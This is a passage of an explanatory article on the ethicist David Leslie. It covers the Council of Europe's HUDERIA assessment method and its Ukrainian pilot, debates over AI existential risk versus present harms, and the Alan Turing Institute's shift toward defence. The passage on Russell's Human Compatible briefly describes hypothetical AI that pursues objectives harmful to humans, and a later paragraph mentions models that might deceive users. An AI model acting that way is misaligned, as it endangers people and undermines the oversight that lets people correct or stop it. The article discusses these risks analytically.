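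The mitigation plan, formerly a piece of the third part of the proposal, has replaced the assurance case, which was the fourth part. An assurance case would have required the supermarket to state a claim, such as "the ranking does not disadvantage parents", and set out the evidence for it in a form that applicants could inspect. A mitigation plan records what the company intends to do, which gives outsiders less to challenge. This is a loss for a method that began with Leslie, who had insisted since his chapter on Turing that people who make judgements owe others their reasons.

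The recommendation on stakeholder engagement has also become weaker. For high-risk systems, the team had recommended "comprehensive" engagement throughout the project. The Council of Europe now says that organisations can consider this step, and that they may reorder the parts or use only some of them.

Some of the missing detail came later. The committee had postponed the questionnaires and detailed guidance to 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA)* (2025). At its last meeting, in November 2025, the committee adopted a set of questions, explanations and examples for the risk analysis, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). Yet the Council of Europe's *COBRA Resources* describes these materials as neither best practices nor minimum standards.

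A successor committee met in April 2026 and discussed further guidance on stakeholder engagement, who is responsible for what in an AI project, and how to buy AI systems. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) lists Leslie as the invited expert on all three.

### Training and the Ukrainian pilot

The Council of Europe began teaching the method in June 2025 at a three-day "HUDERIA Academy" in Strasbourg. About 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and campaigners attended, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), and 20 to 25 technical experts were due to meet straight afterwards to discuss whether the method was practical. A second expert meeting in February 2026 considered an online version.

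Ukraine had already tried it out on real products. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk, describes a pilot that the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran in 2024–2025. Klymchuk advised the deputy minister on European integration and international AI policy. The ministry opened the pilot with a national webinar in September 2024 and gave each company a mentor with legal knowledge to help it through the assessment. The products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app that uses a camera, a career-planning tool, software that fills in doctors' reports, and technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma.

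The companies asked for three additions: basic training in human rights, more examples of how severe a given harm would be for different groups, and help checking their compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time. The organisers provided the training during the pilot, as a presentation. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI "sandbox", a scheme in which companies test products with expert support.

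Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot a "blueprint" for putting the treaty into practice, which is more than their account supports. Both had a stake in the project, and they do not report how many companies finished the assessment, how long it took, or whether any company changed or dropped a product because of it. The result is also harder to generalise because the companies in the pilot had mentors, and most companies that adopt the method will not. The pilot began two months before the committee adopted HUDERIA, and its participants wrote a "project summary report", which appears in the 2021 proposal but not in the adopted text. They may therefore have tested something closer to the team's original design.

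The requests are the most useful result. Companies could not judge severity consistently without examples, which is a problem for a method that leaves so much to judgement.

### A voluntary method and a treaty not yet in force

The Council of Europe states that HUDERIA is not mandatory and should not be used to interpret the Framework Convention. The 2021 team wrote its proposal to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework, but the Convention does not bind anyone yet. Albania became its 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, joining the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union among others, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of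 Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

There is a good case for keeping the method voluntary. The signatories have very different legal systems, and a fixed procedure would probably have put some of them off. Many organisations already carry out other assessments, such as those under the EU's AI Act, and the Ukrainian companies worried about doing the same work twice. Governments can also revise guidance more easily than a treaty, which matters because the technology changes quickly.

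ECNL, a European legal centre for civil society, and Data Society, an American research institute, warned in a letter about the proposal that HUDERIA could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". A company might fill in the forms, skip the meeting with applicants and advertise its commitment to human rights. The adopted text does little to prevent this, because the steps that cost the most and are most likely to reveal something unwelcome are optional.

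Whether that matters depends largely on the treaty. If governments have a legal duty to manage these risks, they can reasonably choose between HUDERIA and another method that works. But the duty is looser for private companies than for public bodies, since each government may decide how to cover them. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to companies, while the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The protection for the supermarket's applicants would therefore depend on national or EU law, and HUDERIA would add to it only if the company or its government chose to use it.

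## Public views on AI risk and the Institute's change of direction, 2019 to 2026

### The review of *Human Compatible*

In October 2019, four months after his guide for the public sector came out, Leslie reviewed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* in the journal *Nature*. The review, "Raging robots, hapless humans", dealt with existential risk, which in this debate means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Russell, a computer scientist, had opened the 2013 Oxford conference where Leslie spoke about Turing.

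Russell thinks most AI research rests on a mistake. Engineers give machines a fixed objective and make them better at achieving it, but they cannot write down everything people care about. In one of his thought experiments, a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic does so by a method that suffocates everyone.

His remedy is to leave the machine unsure of its objective. Its only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, which it doesn't know at first and has to learn from how they behave. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that people would rate a plan at +10 and a 20% chance that they would rate it at −20. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because people would veto the plan in the bad case. A machine that was certain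 of its objective would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that people know what they want and answer accordingly.

Leslie wrote that Russell had failed to show that we will "ever see the arrival of a 'second intelligent species'", and he did not consider a machine intelligent if it would suffocate humanity to repair the oceans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made similar points in the New York Times later that month.

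Much of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Russell uses it to mean skill at achieving objectives, whereas Leslie expects it to include good judgement, much as he expected a true calculator to be answerable for its results in his chapter on Turing. The danger depends on what the machine can do, even if Leslie is right about the word. His objection would remove the danger only if any machine able to re-engineer the oceans had to share human values. Such a machine would probably have to understand what people want, but it could do so without sharing their values, as a con artist does.

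Leslie's doubt that machines will ever match people was easier to hold in 2019 than it is now, after seven years of rapid progress. Russell argued for starting safety research early on the grounds that nobody knew when that might happen or how long it would take to make such machines safe, so his case did not depend on a confident forecast.

Leslie rejected Russell's picture of the machine as a rival species, but he did not dismiss extinction as a subject. Two years earlier he had been writing a book about politics in an age of extinction risk. According to Queen Mary University of London, he studies how AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering put pressure on the norms by which people regulate their behaviour.

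### Children's rights and the AI Safety Summit

In November 2023 the UK government held its AI Safety Summit, which focused on the most capable models. On 2 November Leslie led an event alongside it, "AI at a Turing Point", which focused instead on data justice and children's rights. Queen Mary hosted the event with the Turing Institute, Parliament's all-party group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre, and the workbooks had their official launch there. The speakers included Baroness Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights.

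Leslie complained that people had paid too little attention to AI systems that affect children, and even less to age-appropriate design. "It's like a ticking timebomb," he said, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event*. In the keynote, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO argued that computing power, skills, infrastructure and energy were concentrating in a few places, and that early inequality would lead to inequality later.

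Early in 2024 Leslie helped to launch UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory at a forum in Slovenia. The observatory, which the Turing Institute developed with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, lets countries share information about how ready they are to adopt AI responsibly. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first to do so. The university's announcement, *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*, uses the time bomb comparison again, this time to warn about AI ethics in general. Leslie was calmer in his quoted statement, where he called AI "transformative, for better or worse" and said he wanted the observatory to include people who had been left out of the international discussion.

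### "Future shock" and the power of a few firms

Leslie set out his view of generative AI most fully in "Future Shock", a special issue of the Harvard Data Science Review. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other content. The title comes from a 1970 book by the American writer Alvin Toffler about societies that change faster than their members can adapt. Leslie co-edited the issue with the computer scientists Francine Berman and Ralf Herbrich, according to the Harvard Data Science Review's podcast *Future Shock*. Xiao-Li Meng, the Harvard statistician who hosted the podcast, wrote the title article with Leslie (Leslie and Meng, 2024). In December 2023, the University of Massachusetts advertised a panel in which Meng and the editors discussed the issue's themes (UMass, 2023). They asked, among other questions, whether the pace of generative AI was putting unsustainable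 pressure on accepted norms and practices.

Leslie also wrote an article for the issue with Antonella Perini, one of his regular co-authors. In *Future Shock*, Leslie and Perini (2024) ask why governments were so unprepared for generative AI when officials, companies, academics and campaigners had been drafting AI standards and principles since long before ChatGPT. After firms released these systems to the public, worry about them grew faster than effective regulation. Leslie and Perini call this gap an international policy and governance crisis.

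Their explanation starts with authorities that often failed to enforce existing data protection and copyright laws, and regulators that had too little expertise in AI. The public had little say in writing technical standards. Some organisations engaged in "ethics washing", advertising principles instead of changing their conduct, and some states helped them by deregulating.

Leslie and Perini also treat the growth of the models and the growth of the industry as separate causes of risk. Developers trained models on so much data that nobody could know everything in it, and the models became harder to interpret and developed abilities that nobody had planned. At the same time, companies rushed them into commercial use. A flaw that would harm hardly anyone in a laboratory can reach millions of people at once through a search engine, an office program or a homework app.

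A few large companies drove both kinds of growth because they controlled the data, computing power and skilled staff. This gave them disproportionate influence over the pace of growth, and market incentives rewarded speed. Leslie and Perini warn that, if left unchecked, the companies' lead would bring them still more power.

This argument is convincing about who was in control but less convincing about the haste. The firms hurried largely because they were competing, and a company without rivals could wait, so breaking them up might make them hurry more. Weak enforcement is a better explanation, since competition does less damage when a regulator can keep an unsafe product off the market. The claim that governance lagged has also held up well. The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention, on which Leslie had advised, in the month the article appeared, and the treaty is still not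 in force.

In *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, published in the same journal, Leslie, Ashurst and 15 co-authors used the argument against the AI Safety Summit itself. They point out that politicians spoke of a turning point for humanity and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes. The summit used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. Leslie and his co-authors ask who "has their hands on the wheel": who sets the agenda for these models, who owns the means of producing them, and who gains or suffers as a result. They think these questions are more fundamental than questions about unexpected capabilities or safety tests before release. They propose making AI a global public utility under democratic control, with communities helping to decide what it is for.

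People who fear extinction could accept the complaint about voluntary commitments, which hardly match the danger the politicians described. The ranking of the questions is harder to defend, because neither can replace the other. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl, and public ownership did not make its design safe. A democratic AI utility would still need to test whether its models could deceive users or help someone build a weapon. But testing also depends on power, because a company that finds a serious fault can release the model anyway unless somebody has the authority to stop it.

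### Existential risk and present harms

Leslie came closest to calling existential risk a distraction in *Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a paper that his Turing Institute colleague Andrés Domínguez Hernández wrote with him and others. It sorts the risks and harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, into 14 categories and maps their effects on individuals, society and the natural world. The risks and harms range from discriminatory or false output to the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Domínguez Hernández, Leslie and their colleagues argue that discussions of AI governance have put too much emphasis on technical safety and on catastrophic or existential risks, drawing attention away from urgent social and ethical problems.

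Mhairi Aitken, another of his co-authors, went further, telling the Science Media Centre, a UK press office for scientists, that claims about AI threatening humanity served as a "distraction technique" for big technology companies.

Leslie does worry about severe misuse. Queen Mary University of London held an event on 20 June 2024 to launch the special issue's policy forum. According to the university, Leslie said there that the "problem of dual use", the possibility that people will turn generative AI into a weapon, needed immediate attention. The panel also called for investment in AI safety research.

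This warning is consistent with his 2019 review. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes by which AI might cause extinction. People might use it to make weapons or have an accident with it, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. As an example of misuse, they cite researchers who had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Leslie could doubt in 2019 that machines would become a rival to humanity and still worry in 2024 about what people would do with them. That worry does not commit him to thinking that misuse could kill everyone.

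Swoboda and colleagues also reply to the claim that existential risk is a distraction, which they reconstruct as an argument in two steps. The first step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.

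The seven philosophers and researchers behind the reply doubt that talk of existential risk caused these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories and argue that people should discuss present harms too. Risto Uuk, one of the seven, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

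In three survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, Cheung found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to the idea of a threat to humanity.

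Both findings can be true, because people can worry about two things at once, while a government has only enough officials and summits for a limited number of issues. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion but more plausible as a claim about official agendas, which is how Leslie and his co-authors use it. Cheung's finding shows that the agenda moved, but showing that work on bias or privacy suffered as a result would take further evidence.

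Leslie's recent publications cover similar subjects. Queen Mary University of London's *Publications* lists "Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?", on scientific discovery in the age of generative AI, under 2025. It also lists "Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence", which Leslie wrote with Domínguez Hernández, Perini and others, on power, accountability and governance around the world.

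### The Institute's turn to defence

At the Turing Institute, research on ethics and social policy competed with defence rather than with work on existential risk. The Institute was in trouble before ministers intervened. In 2024 a review by its public funder, UK Research and Innovation, found "a clear need" to change its governance and leadership, and at the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. The Institute later warned about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* reported. A shortage of money was not the obvious cause. The Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, pointed to £100 million of core funding from 2024 in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing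 Institute to step down*, and presented the restructuring as a way to concentrate on fewer priorities.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Gurr. He wanted the Institute to switch its focus to defence and national security and urged "careful consideration" of who should run it, according to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer as *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns*. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the Institute's funding. On 15 August the Institute agreed to do more on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (technology that the UK controls itself), as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported.

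The day before, an opinion piece in the online magazine UnHerd (2025) had criticised the Institute's older work. It named online safety and health inequality as areas that Kyle thought the Institute should leave alone. According to the piece, the Institute had been slow to recognise the importance of large language models and had spent too much time on politicised arguments about ethics. The criticism about language models has some merit, and Leslie's own 2019 guide concentrated on other kinds of AI. But the government also used the ethics work. One department had its own version of Leslie's framework, and official guidance still recommended the 2019 guide months after Kyle's letter.

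The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, after staff unrest over job cuts and scrapped projects. Kyle lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The London School of Economics (LSE) appointed Helen Margetts, the Public Policy Programme's founding director, to lead its new Global Institute for Technology and Society.

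The change of direction continued after Innes and Kyle left their posts. In October 2026 the Institute advertised for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of up to £115,000. The advertisement lists the Institute's main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI (The Alan Turing Institute, *Vacancy Search Results*). The list omits ethics and public policy, although researchers could still study them within those areas. On 30 November an academic review found the Institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

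Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, who now runs the Institute, argues that the UK needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut it off. Leslie also objects to depending on a few powerful companies, but he and his co-authors want the public to decide what AI is for. A British model would protect the country from being cut off, but it would not give the public any more say in how the government or the army used it.

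### Leslie's current post

It is unclear whether Leslie still works at the Institute. The latest source with its own date, his 2025 speaker profile for the SXSW London festival, lists both his directorship and his chair. His Queen Mary University of London profile still listed the directorship in May 2026, but only the chair in November 2026. An undated staff list, AI Standards Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, still listed him as director in August 2026.

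Leslie remains a professor at Queen Mary, and he was the Institute's director of ethics research until at least 2025. He may well have left that post since then, though a sentence missing from a web page is weak evidence of it.
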